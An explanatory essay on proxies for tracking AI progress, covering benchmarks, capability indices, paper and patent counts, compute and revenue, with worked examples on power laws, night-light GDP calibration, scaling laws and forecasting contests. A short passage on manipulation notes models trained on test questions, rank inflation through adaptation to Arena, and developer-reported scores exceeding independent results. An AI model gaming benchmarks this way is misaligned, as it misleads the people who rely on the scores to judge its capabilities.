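# Measurable proxies for tracking AI progress in real time

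## What is a proxy for AI progress, and what makes a good one?

A proxy is a quantity that people measure as a sign of another quantity, its target, that they cannot measure. Climate scientists use the width of tree rings as a proxy for past summer temperatures, and economists have used a country's brightness at night as a proxy for its economic output where official statistics are poor. For artificial intelligence (AI), the target is progress in what AI systems can do. Common proxies include the number of research papers, scores on standard tests, shipments of computer chips and the revenue of AI companies.

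Many technologies hardly need a proxy because we can measure their progress directly. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022), a study of technology forecasting, separates direct measures of progress, such as cost per unit, power output or efficiency, from indirect ones, such as counts of patents and papers. A solar panel, for example, gets better when it turns a larger share of the light that falls on it into electricity. AI has no equivalent measure, because people use the same kind of system for many different tasks, and performance on them changes at very different speeds.

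The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows how widely AI performance varies by task. On tests in which AI systems operate an ordinary computer, the success rate had risen from roughly 12% to 66%, but robots still completed only 12% of household tasks. A Google system earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right about half the time, compared with 90% for people. Anyone who wants to combine these results into a single figure has to decide how much each task should count, because the data don't determine the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI trends, accepts that no "single, objective measure" of long-term improvement exists.

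Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, come closest to measuring progress directly, but they are imperfect too. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its own index of benchmark results, according to its *Publications* page. Many benchmarks also have a maximum score. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) points out that scores on tests of language modelling or image classification cannot grow forever, and that models already score perfectly on a well-known test of recognising handwritten digits. Once models reach the maximum, nobody can tell from the score whether they are still improving.

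A reading once a year also goes out of date quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held first place on it for roughly a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July 2026 that no later model had led for as long. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted by Epoch's count a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news article on the same data, adds that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate a yearly survey catches about one leader in seven. (A new model can take first place by a fraction of a point, so these changes show how soon a reading ages. They are weak evidence about how fast capability grows.)

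### Levels, growth rates and the frontier

The level of a proxy is its value at a given date. Its growth rate is the change over a period divided by the value at the start of that period. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), which tracks AI patents from 1990 to 2020, uses the usual formula, where N(t) is the number of patents in year t:

growth rate = (N(t) − N(t−1)) / N(t−1)

Suppose that an archive receives 1,000 papers on some subject in one year, 1,200 in the next and 1,440 in the third. The level in the third year is 1,440. The growth rate is 20% in both intervals, although the archive gained 200 papers in the first and 240 in the second. The doubling time is the time that a steadily growing quantity takes to double, and it follows from the growth rate g:

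doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

With g at 0.20, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.182, or about 3.8 years. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 papers is as tall as the step from 2,000 to 4,000. The archive's papers would form a straight line on this scale. A line that bends upwards means the growth rate is rising.

Growth rates are often more trustworthy than levels. Stanford HAI's report counts about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 206,880 of them have at least ten "stars" from other users. The counts differ by a factor of 27, but Stanford HAI finds that they follow a similar path over time. A loose definition can make a level almost meaningless and still leave a usable growth rate, as long as the definition stays equally loose from year to year.

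Percentage growth only makes sense for a quantity with a true zero, such as a paper count or revenue. The ECI has no true zero. Globaia explains that its scale is arbitrary, because Epoch AI set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch could have started the scale anywhere, so a rise from 140 to 154 is not a 10% improvement. People instead state the index's growth in points per year, which Epoch puts at 14 since September 2024.

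That figure describes the frontier, the best performance reached by any model released up to a given date. The frontier never falls, and it moves in steps. By Epoch's figures, it was 136.6 in September 2024 with o1-mini, 142.7 in December with o1, 144.6 at the end of March 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 147.1 in mid-April with OpenAI's o3. After December it did not move for more than three months, then rose twice in about two weeks, so a growth rate calculated from two readings close together depends heavily on when the steps occur.

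### Four families of proxy

Proxies for AI progress fall into four families, each measuring a different stage in the life of the technology: inputs, research output, model performance and use. Inputs are the computing power, money and staff that go into making AI. Research output covers papers and patents. Using these as proxies assumes, as Glavackij and colleagues state, that technological progress shows up as activity in technological texts. Model performance covers benchmarks, the indices that combine them, and the time horizon, a measure by the testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Use covers what people do with AI and what they pay for it.

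| Family | Quantity | Who publishes it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research output | Papers | arXiv, the largest open archive of papers before peer review | As authors submit them |
| | | Stanford HAI | Yearly |
| | Patents | Patent offices; Stanford HAI, from European Patent Office data | Yearly in the AI Index |
| Model performance | Single benchmarks | Developers and independent testers | With new models |
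| | Capability indices | Epoch AI (the ECI) | As it scores new models |
| | Time horizon | METR | Irregularly, as it tests models |
| Inputs | Chip shipments, spending on compute | Epoch AI, as estimates | Quarterly for some companies |
| | Staff in relevant occupations | National statistics offices | Yearly |
| Use | Revenue | Companies | Quarterly if listed, otherwise irregularly |
| | Adoption by firms and the public | Stanford HAI, from surveys and other data | Yearly |
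| | Share of code written by AI | AI laboratories, about themselves | Irregularly |

A proxy can belong to more than one family. Revenue is a sign of use when the company sells AI models, but a sign of inputs when it sells chips. Douglas and Verstyuk use revenue as a sign of inputs, comparing that of Nvidia, the leading maker of the processors that train AI models, with all US investment in computer equipment. The ratio rose from 3% in 2010 to 18% in 2022, which they interpret as a sign that AI was taking a growing share of the world's computing.

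The families also differ in timing. According to earlier research cited by Glavackij and colleagues, trends appear in scientific articles four to five years before they appear in patents. A patent count and a paper count for the same year may therefore reflect different stages of the same work.

### Three properties

People who look for a running measure of AI progress usually ask for three properties.

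- Frequent measurement, because a monthly or quarterly series lets an observer notice a change of pace soon after it happens.
- Steady growth, because a departure stands out against a near-constant rate, and because an observer can extend a steady line across a short gap in the data.
- A power-law relation to progress, meaning that the target is proportional to a fixed power of the proxy, because an observer can then convert a growth rate of the proxy into a growth rate of the target by multiplying by that power, the exponent.

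Researchers disagree about how steadily real proxies grow. Douglas and Verstyuk find roughly constant exponential growth over long periods in many measures, with papers and patents doubling about every ten years and computing resources about every two. Epoch AI studies a shorter, more recent period and finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Both findings can be right, because a long series of yearly counts can look smooth even if the growth rate of a newer measure changes during the same period.

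A deeper difficulty with the third property is that nobody can measure the target, so nobody can check directly whether a proxy has a power-law relation to it. Researchers can instead check how two proxies relate to each other, as Douglas and Verstyuk do when they relate computing power and the number of people in AI-related occupations to papers, patents and benchmark results. A good fit supports a claim about progress only as far as one already trusts papers, patents and benchmarks as measures of progress.

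### Practical conditions

A series can look good on all three counts and still fail in use, usually for duller reasons.

A good proxy keeps the same definition over time. *Measuring artificial intelligence* counts AI patents under four definitions: one based on keywords, one based on science, and one each from the World Intellectual Property Organization and the US patent office. Any of them would work, but a series that switches between them will show growth or decline that never happened. Capability indices have the same weakness. Until November 2026, Globaia's chart used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Version 5 of that index gave new scores only to the newest models, so they could not be compared with earlier ones, and Globaia switched to the ECI.

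Prompt publication matters as much as frequent measurement. Patent offices grant patents all year round, but the latest patent data and paper counts in the April 2026 AI Index are for 2024.

A good proxy's early figures should also change little when they are revised. Epoch refits the whole ECI as it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points. With a trend of 14 points a year, a three-point shift equals about eleven weeks of progress, which is longer than the median model stays at the top. In November 2026 Epoch also changed the index's statistical method, partly to improve its uncertainty estimates. Paper counts can be unstable too. The share of AI papers with no known country rose to 39% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to a probable change in the database's records.

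A long history shows how much a proxy normally varies, which gives older proxies an advantage. Douglas and Verstyuk had 26 observations for papers and 22 for computer chess, but 14 for the index they built from thousands of benchmarks and nine for language modelling. They regard even several decades of yearly data as a small sample, because each year's figure depends so much on the one before.

The last condition is resistance to manipulation, which becomes harder to meet as a proxy becomes better known. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a model's rank on Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two models, may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Models trained on the test questions get inflated scores, and some have done worse in independent tests than their developers reported. Chip purchases are harder for a company to inflate, because chips cost money.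 The share of code written by AI is much easier to manipulate, because the laboratory that publishes the figure also produces it and outsiders can do little to check it.

### The Stanford AI Index as a yearly yardstick

The AI Index is the best-known attempt to cover all four families in one publication. Stanford HAI (2026) has published it since 2017 and describes it as an annual snapshot. The 2026 edition covers papers, patents, benchmark results, computing power, investment and adoption, and much of the data goes back a decade or more.

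Such a report shows slow changes well. The number of AI patents granted worldwide rose by an average of about 29% a year between 2010 and 2024, from 3,866 to 131,121, but by only 8.2% between 2023 and 2024. Annual data are enough to show this slowdown, though readers had to wait until April 2026 to learn of it.

The report contains almost no direct information about the current quarter. Its data on papers and patents are from 2024, its corporate adoption figures are from 2025, and its Arena scores are from March 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI. The two rankings use different methods, but neither of these later models was on the market in March.

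The yearly figures are still useful for comparison. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind leading AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, or 1.35 times a quarter. Epoch estimates that the computing power in the AI chips shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house processors, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, well above the long-run rate. But that estimate covers one supplier in one quarter, and Broadcom switched to more powerful chips partway through, so the increase may reflect its product cycle more than the pace of AI.

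## What does a power law between proxy and progress allow?

Write X for the proxy, P for progress, b for the exponent and c for a constant. A power law between proxy and progress then has the form:

P = cX^b

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the power into a multiplication:

ln P = ln c + b ln X

On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope b. Now compare two dates. The term ln c is the same at both, so it drops out:

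change in ln P = b × (change in ln X)

The logarithm of progress therefore grows b times as fast as the logarithm of the proxy. Every doubling adds ln 2 to a logarithm, whatever the starting level, and a logarithm that rises b times as fast takes 1/b times as long to gain ln 2. This gives the rule for doubling times:

doubling time of P = doubling time of X / b

When growth is measured in logarithms, progress grows at exactly b times the rate of the proxy. This common shorthand is only approximate for ordinary percentages. When the proxy grows by a fraction g, progress grows by (1 + g)^b − 1. If b is 0.5, a proxy that grows 5% a year implies progress of 2.47% a year, which is close to half the proxy's rate, but a proxy that grows 100% a year implies only 41%. Doubling times are safer to use for fast-growing quantities because they need no such correction.

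If a hypothetical proxy doubles every 12 months and the exponent is 0.5, progress doubles every 24 months. If researchers know only that the exponent is between 0.3 and 0.7, progress could double as slowly as every 40 months (at 0.3) or as quickly as about every 17 months (at 0.7). Measuring the proxy perfectly would not narrow that range, because all the uncertainty is in the exponent.

### When the proxy speeds up

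An observer who knows that progress follows a power law in the proxy, but doesn't know the exponent b, can still work out by what factor progress has sped up, though not how fast it is. If the invented proxy starts doubling every 8 months instead of every 12, it is growing 1.5 times as fast. With b at 0.5, the doubling time of progress falls from 24 months to 16. With b at 0.3, it falls from 40 months to 27. Progress grows 1.5 times as fast as before in both cases, because the same b multiplies the growth rate before and after the change and cancels out of the comparison.

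This only works if b stays the same. Suppose the proxy keeps doubling every 12 months while b for new growth falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Progress now doubles every 30 months instead of every 24, but the proxy grows at the same rate as before. A faster proxy and a lower b can also cancel out. If the proxy speeds up to a doubling every 8 months while b falls to one third, progress still doubles every 24 months. Something like this could happen to a paper count if researchers began to divide the same results among more papers.

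The constant c has to stay put as well. If it drifts, its own growth is added to that of progress:

change in ln P = change in ln c + b × (change in ln X)

If c drifts, progress is changing for reasons that the proxy doesn't measure. An observer who ignores this drift will get the pace of progress wrong even with the right exponent.

### The logarithmic alternative

Progress might instead depend on the logarithm of the proxy:

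P = a + b ln X

Under a logarithmic law, each doubling of the proxy adds a fixed amount, b × ln 2, to progress, instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor as a power law does. If the proxy grows exponentially, progress therefore grows only linearly. The table compares the two laws for a proxy that doubles every year. In both, progress starts at 1 and b is 0.5.

| Year | Proxy | Progress under the power law | Progress under the logarithmic law |
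|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.66 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32.00 | 4.47 |

The laws differ by about 5% after one year, which the noise in most real data would hide, but by a factor of seven after ten years. A law that fits a short record well may therefore be useless for forecasting.

The logarithmic law can also be read as a power law whose exponent keeps shrinking. A 1% rise in the proxy raises progress by roughly b/P per cent. Because P keeps growing, this effective exponent falls from 0.5 at the start of the table to 0.11 in the tenth year. A power law calibrated in the first year would therefore overstate the growth rate of progress more than fourfold by the tenth year.

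(The choice between the laws depends partly on the units. If someone already reports progress on a logarithmic scale, a straight line in those units is a power law in the original ones. Whether AI progress has a natural scale is a question about capability indices.)

### Why papers might follow either law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed both a power law and a logarithmic law for science. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), as quoted by Furner (2002), he used *Rousseau's law* to put the volume of important work at the square root of total output, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. He put the volume of first-rate work at the logarithm of total output.

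Under the square-root law, a field with 10,000 papers has 100 important ones, and a field with a million has 1,000. A hundredfold increase in papers therefore produces ten times as many important ones, and their share falls from 1% to 0.1%. Under the logarithmic law (base 10), the same increase raises the number of first-rate results from 4 to 6.

In *Epistemology*, Rescher (2003) estimates that the scientific literature doubles about every 15 years and the number of important results perhaps every 30, which matches the rule for doubling times when b is 0.5. He argues that crucial insights have accumulated at a constant pace.

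He argues for the logarithm by measuring the significance of new information as its ratio to the information already there. Ten papers add 10% to a literature of 100, but a literature of 10,000 needs 1,000 more papers for the same 10%. If I is the amount of information, each addition ΔI counts for ΔI/I, and as the literature grows these ratios add up to the logarithm of I. The mathematics is sound, but he builds the conclusion into his definition of significance. Anyone who thinks a great discovery counts for as much in a large literature as in a small one has no reason to accept that definition.

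The book also conflates the two laws at one point. Rescher writes that doubling knowledge takes four times the information, which is true under the square-root law. Under the logarithmic law, doubling knowledge requires squaring the information. In the base-10 example, raising knowledge from 4 to 8 takes 100 million papers, not 40,000.

His historical evidence is mixed. He cites the number of Nobel Prizes and other high awards as a sign that first-rate work grows linearly, but the Nobel committees give roughly the same number of prizes each year by rule, so that total would grow linearly however science progressed. He also cites the growing number of recognised branches of science. By his own figures, a US government register divided physics into 90 specialties in 1954 and 210 in 1970. That is about 5% growth a year, the same rate he uses for the scientific literature. Two readings from one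 register aren't conclusive, but they fit a logarithmic law badly.

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) provides a better test, using publication data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The logarithmic law held except in the early phases of the two disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Higher levels of quality grew more slowly than lower ones, as Rescher had claimed. But the relation between growth in manpower and growth in first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly over time, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science advances in cycles. He also found constant or increasing returns for new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics.

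Wagner-Döbler's results suggest that the exponent may depend on the age of a field. If AI research is passing from a square-root phase into a logarithmic one, a paper count that keeps growing at the same rate will not reveal the slowdown. However, Cotton-Barratt, who has written on logarithmic returns to research, notes that the test measures the number of first-rate contributors, and that nobody knows how well this number tracks progress in a field.

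The exponent also depends on how strict the standard for progress is. Rescher (2006), in *Quality Retardation*, argues that the growth rate is lower at each higher standard of quality. The exponent b is 1 if every paper counts as progress, but may be 0.5 if only important papers count. Stricter standards push b closer to zero, and the logarithm is the limiting case, since (X^b − 1)/b approaches ln X as b approaches zero. Two people can therefore agree on every paper count and still disagree about how fast a field is progressing, because they have different standards for progress.

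Rescher accepts citations as a rough measure of importance, and they seem to offer an objective way to set the standard. His reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that authors cite papers for many reasons, sometimes to attack a fashionable idea they consider worthless. One could correct for this by imagining an ideal literature in which citations always reflect merit, but the reviewer points out that this correction already assumes a judgement of quality.

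### Night-time light: an exponent estimated from data

Economists could estimate an exponent for one proxy, night-time light, because they had reasonable measurements of its target. US Air Force weather satellites record the light that human settlements give off at night, and the digital archive begins in 1992. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) compared this light with gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, using data on 188 countries from 1992 to 2008.

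A country's brightness is not a reliable guide to how rich it is. Bangladesh is brighter on average than Canada because it is far more densely populated. They therefore removed each country's average and each year's worldwide average from both the light and GDP series, to see whether a country's GDP rose by more than usual when its lights did. The exponent was 0.28. When they compared total growth between 1992–93 and 2005–06, it was 0.32, so 10% more growth in light went with about 3% more growth in GDP.

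Henderson and colleagues also tested the power law. If the exponent changed with the size of the increase in light, a curve would fit the logarithms better than a straight line. The curve did not fit better. The fit was still loose, with growth in light accounting for 28% of the variation in long-run growth between countries.

The looseness affects the exponent too. Turning the question around, Henderson and colleagues estimated how much light increases when true income grows by 1%, and their preferred answer was 1.15%. Inverting this gives an exponent of 1/1.15, or 0.87, for income as a power of light. That is nearly three times the exponent they fitted. The difference comes from noise in the light measurements: sensors vary between satellites, and a growing steel industry gives off more light than a growing software industry. Their formula for the fitted exponent is

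fitted b = (1/β) × β²σ_y² / (β²σ_y² + σ_x²)

where β is the response of light to income, σ_y² is the variance of true income growth, and σ_x² is the variance of the noise in light. The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in light growth that reflects income. With their estimates (1.15, 0.054 and 0.128) it is about 0.36, and the fitted exponent should be about 0.31. The value they obtained for low- and middle-income countries, the group behind these estimates, was 0.327.

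Which exponent to use depends on the purpose. If a country's lights grow 10% more than those of its peers, the best guess is that its income grew about 3% more, because much of an unusual brightening is likely to be noise. Dividing by 1.15 would give almost 9%, which would be right only if the light measurements contained no noise. The same holds for any noisy proxy for AI progress: an exponent suited to prediction understates how strongly the proxy and progress are connected.

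The value of 1.15 also depends on an assumption. The data provide three quantities: the variance of measured GDP growth, the variance of light growth, and their covariance. But there are four unknowns because GDP figures are also noisy, so Henderson and colleagues assumed that 90% of the variation in reported growth was real in the countries with better statistics. If they had assumed 60%, the estimated response of light to income would have been 1.72. Anyone who calibrates a proxy against AI benchmarks needs a similar assumption about how much of the variation in benchmark scores is real.

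Henderson and colleagues used their exponent in two ways. First, they corrected official growth figures for 30 countries with very weak statistics by averaging reported growth and growth predicted from light, with nearly equal weights. Myanmar reported growth of 10% a year, the light-based prediction was 3.3%, and the combined estimate was 6.5%. Burundi, which had been through a civil war, reported a decline of 0.7% a year. The light-based prediction was growth of 2.9%, and the combined estimate was growth of 1.1%.

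Burundi is also an example of a drifting constant. In the equation behind these predictions, a country whose lights did not change would still have grown by about 2.8% a year. Almost all of Burundi's predicted growth comes from this constant. It absorbs whatever changed in all countries at once, including the satellites' sensors and lighting technology. Henderson and colleagues could estimate it because they had many countries to compare.

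Light can also be used to estimate growth in places for which nobody publishes GDP. In sub-Saharan Africa, the log of light grew by 0.131 more inland than near the coast between 1992–93 and 2007–08. Multiplying this by the power law's exponent, 0.327, implies that inland GDP grew about 4% more over the 15 years. The calculation doesn't need the power law's constant, because anything common to both regions cancels.

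Light was less good at showing sudden changes. During the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia's GDP fell by 13% between 1997 and 1998, while its light fell by 6%. With an exponent of about 0.3, a 6% fall in light implies a fall in GDP of less than 2%. When Henderson and colleagues looked only at departures from each country's long-run trend, the exponent dropped from 0.28 to 0.18 for the full set of countries, but only from 0.31 to 0.27 for low- and middle-income countries. They recommend light mainly for measuring long-run growth. People who watch AI proxies usually want to know about departures from a trend, and an exponent estimated from decades of growth may not apply to a burst of a few months.

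AI also lacks the measurable target and the two independent data sources that made this calibration possible. Light readings come from a satellite and GDP figures from a statistics office, so their errors are probably unrelated. Henderson and colleagues show that errors in GDP do not bias the fitted exponent as long as this is true. Papers and benchmark scores are less independent, because a surge of interest in one benchmark can produce both more papers about it and higher scores on it without wider progress.

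### Scaling laws: power laws from experiments

Machine learning also has power laws, called scaling laws, which researchers establish by experiment. They relate the resources used to train a model to its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They found that loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, if the model has enough data and training time. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%.

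In such an experiment the researchers choose X. They can train a small model and a large one in the same week, on the same data and with the same code, and see what difference size makes. Researchers who only observe two series over time don't have this control, and any two quantities that grow steadily will fit a power law even if they are unrelated. The study of night-time light falls between these cases because nobody set the brightness of the countries, but 188 of them changed at different rates in the same years.

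Experiments can still give the wrong exponent. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to computing power raised to the power of 0.73. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found an exponent of about 0.5. With ten times the computing power, the best model would be about 5.4 times as large under the earlier result, but about 3.2 times as large under the later one, and trained on correspondingly more text. Hoffmann's team attributed much of the difference to a training setting that the earlier experiments had not adjusted to the length of each run. They could find this out by training more models, but nobody can test the effect of having fewer papers by rerunning the last ten years of AI research.

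Scaling laws are more limited as a guide to progress than their precision suggests. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below. Hoffmann and colleagues include this floor in their equation, and the power laws describe only the loss above it. Loss also doesn't directly measure what a system can do. A 5% reduction might make a large difference to one task and none to another, so researchers have to establish how loss relates to performance separately for each task.

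Scaling experiments also hold training methods fixed, while in the industry those methods keep improving. Developers can now reach a given loss with much less computing power than in 2020, so c has drifted. Multiplying the growth of computing power by an exponent from a scaling experiment therefore leaves out all the progress from better methods.

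## Why is steady growth wanted, and what can it hide?

Steady growth makes a proxy easy to extrapolate and a change of pace easy to notice. The less the growth rate normally varies, the more clearly a change stands out. Suppose growth jumps from 20% to 35% in one year, an increase of 0.118 in the log growth rate. Chance would produce a jump that large about once in a century if the log growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.05, but in more than a quarter of all years if the standard deviation is 0.20. In the second case, the jump is almost no evidence that the underlying pace has changed.

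### Forecasting from a steady trend

Variation also limits how far ahead anyone can extend a trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured that limit using the costs of technologies as different as transistors, solar modules and beer. They describe cost as a random walk with drift. If y_t is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, then

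y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where μ, the drift, is the average change per year and n_t is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. The older method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats every departure from it as temporary. After an unusually good year, the older method implies a return to the line, while the random walk implies normal growth from the new level. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

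Now suppose that a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, then

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The second, τ²/m, comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. This term shrinks as the record gets longer. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation, upwards) for K = 0.10.

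| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 37% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 47% |

A long record hardly helps with next year's value but helps a lot with the value in ten years.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each past year in their data, using only the five most recent yearly changes. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, for up to 20 years ahead, to compare with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They argue that this is because shocks tend to come in runs, with one good year making another more likely. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to at least 16 years, so the older data contained useful information about the trend.

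For solar modules, they had 33 yearly price changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. They concluded that prices would probably keep falling at that rate, with about a 5% chance of being higher in 2030 than in 2013.

These results probably make steady trends look a little more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They based that decision on the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

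AI proxies may also be harder to forecast than most of these costs. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. The log cost of milk in the United States fell by 0.02 a year with a K of 0.02, while that of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 with a K of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, whereas AI proxies such as papers, chip shipments and revenue measure amounts produced or sold. Their exploratory work suggested that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does.

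### The forecasting record on paper counts

Forecasters in several contests have predicted how many AI papers arXiv would receive in a given period, and two of the forecasts look very accurate. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2019), the median forecast for 2019 was 27,360 papers, and the result was 27,050. A second question, now in the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021), covered July to September 2020 and counted papers in five categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, and robotics. The mean forecast was 10,793, and the result was 10,808.

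However, both crowds could keep forecasting until the period in question was mostly or entirely over. Metaculus kept its question open until the end of October 2019, ten months into the year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) closed its question on 1 October, after the quarter had ended. Even then, its crowd put a 25% chance on more than 12,000 papers and 20% on 10,000 or fewer, so it was partly luck that the mean forecast was only 15 papers from the result.

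Other contests closed earlier. Metaculus (2020) asked about six months of papers on few-shot learning, in which a system learns a task from a handful of examples, and Metaculus (2021) asked about a year of them. Another Metaculus (2020) question was about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A question in the RAND archive about all AI papers in the second half of 2021 closed on the first day of that period.

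| Papers | Period | Part of the period over at closing | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | July–September 2020 | All of it | 10,793 | 10,808 | −0.1% |
| All AI | 2019 | 10 of 12 months | 27,360 | 27,050 | +1% |
| Few-shot learning | December 2020–June 2021 | 2 of 6 months | 749 | 744 | +1% |
| Reinforcement learning | December 2020–June 2021 | 2 of 6 months | 1,748 | 1,590 | +10% |
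| Few-shot learning | January 2021–January 2022 | 2 of 12 months | 1,787 | 1,671 | +7% |
| All AI | July–December 2021 | None | Over 30,000 | Under 26,000 | At least +15% |

In the last forecast, the crowd gave a 63% chance to more than 30,000 papers and only a 1% chance to fewer than 26,000, which is what happened. Doubling the count for July to September 2020 gives about 21,600, so the crowd expected growth of nearly 40% in little more than a year. Actual growth was at most about 20%, ignoring seasonal differences between quarters.

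The larger errors all occurred on questions where most of the period still lay ahead, though six questions are too few to establish a rule. Forecasters could estimate a count well when they had already seen much of it. This accuracy is useful for filling a short gap in the data, but it is much weaker evidence that paper counts grow steadily from year to year.

### Any two steady series fit a power law

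Steady growth also has a cost, because it makes a connection between two quantities very hard to test. Suppose that a proxy X grows as e^(rt) and progress P grows as e^(st), where t is time and r and s are the two growth rates. Then t = ln X / r, and putting this into the expression for P gives

P = e^(s ln X / r) = X^(s/r)

P is therefore a power of X, with exponent s/r. Different starting values would only multiply it by a constant. The derivation uses only the two growth rates, so it holds even if X and P are otherwise unrelated.

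Farmer and Lafond's data contain many such pairs. The log cost of solar modules fell by an average of 0.10 a year, and that of Japanese beer by 0.03. At those rates, the cost of beer follows a power law in the cost of solar modules with an exponent of 0.3. Beer gets 19% cheaper every time the cost of modules halves, although the fall in module costs doesn't cause the fall in beer costs.

Statisticians call this kind of result a spurious regression. R², the share of the variation in one series that a fitted line accounts for, does not reveal the problem, because it will be close to 1 for almost any two series with strong trends. Standard significance tests can also mislead, because they assume that each year's error is independent of the last, which is false when shocks accumulate.

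A better test compares growth rates. If the proxy is connected to progress, unusually fast growth in the proxy should coincide with unusually fast progress, or perhaps precede it. The table shows an invented example, with growth measured in logarithms.

| Year | Growth of the proxy | Growth of a connected series | Growth of an unconnected series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
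| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If an analyst plots the levels on logarithmic scales, the connected series gives a perfect straight line with a slope of 0.5. The unconnected series also gives a slope of about 0.5, with an R² of 0.97, which most people would accept as a good proxy relationship. The growth rates distinguish the two series, because their correlation with the proxy's growth is 1 for the connected series and exactly 0 for the unconnected one.

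Analysts can get the same information by subtracting each series' trend and comparing what is left. Both methods remove the trend, which is usually the largest and best-measured part of the data, and keep the small movements, where measurement errors matter most. This can make a real connection look weaker than it is, as the study of night-time light showed. Comparing the same year in both series can also hide a connection if one series lags behind the other.

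Steady growth makes a proxy easier to extrapolate but harder to check. If a proxy grew at exactly the same rate every year, it would have no unusual years, and its own history could never show whether it was connected to progress.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers who study the cost of technology have argued over this problem for decades. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Its general form holds that the cost of a technology falls at a constant exponential rate over time. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture, holds that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units made. The usual interpretation is that manufacturers learn by making things, and cumulative production is a proxy for their effort.

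The choice between the laws matters for policy. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, a government can make solar power cheaper sooner by buying more panels, but if only time matters, buying more panels will not bring the price down any faster.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They made forecasts from past dates and checked them against what happened, as Farmer and Lafond did later. Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind. The forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off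 by a similar amount in the same direction.

Sahal had explained in 1979 why steady growth makes the laws hard to separate. If cost falls exponentially at rate s while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, the algebra of the last section gives Wright's law with an exponent of −s/r. Nagy and colleagues checked whether this accounted for their results and found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology. The exponents they measured directly also clustered tightly around the ratios of the two rates. Production had grown too steadily for their data to separate the laws.

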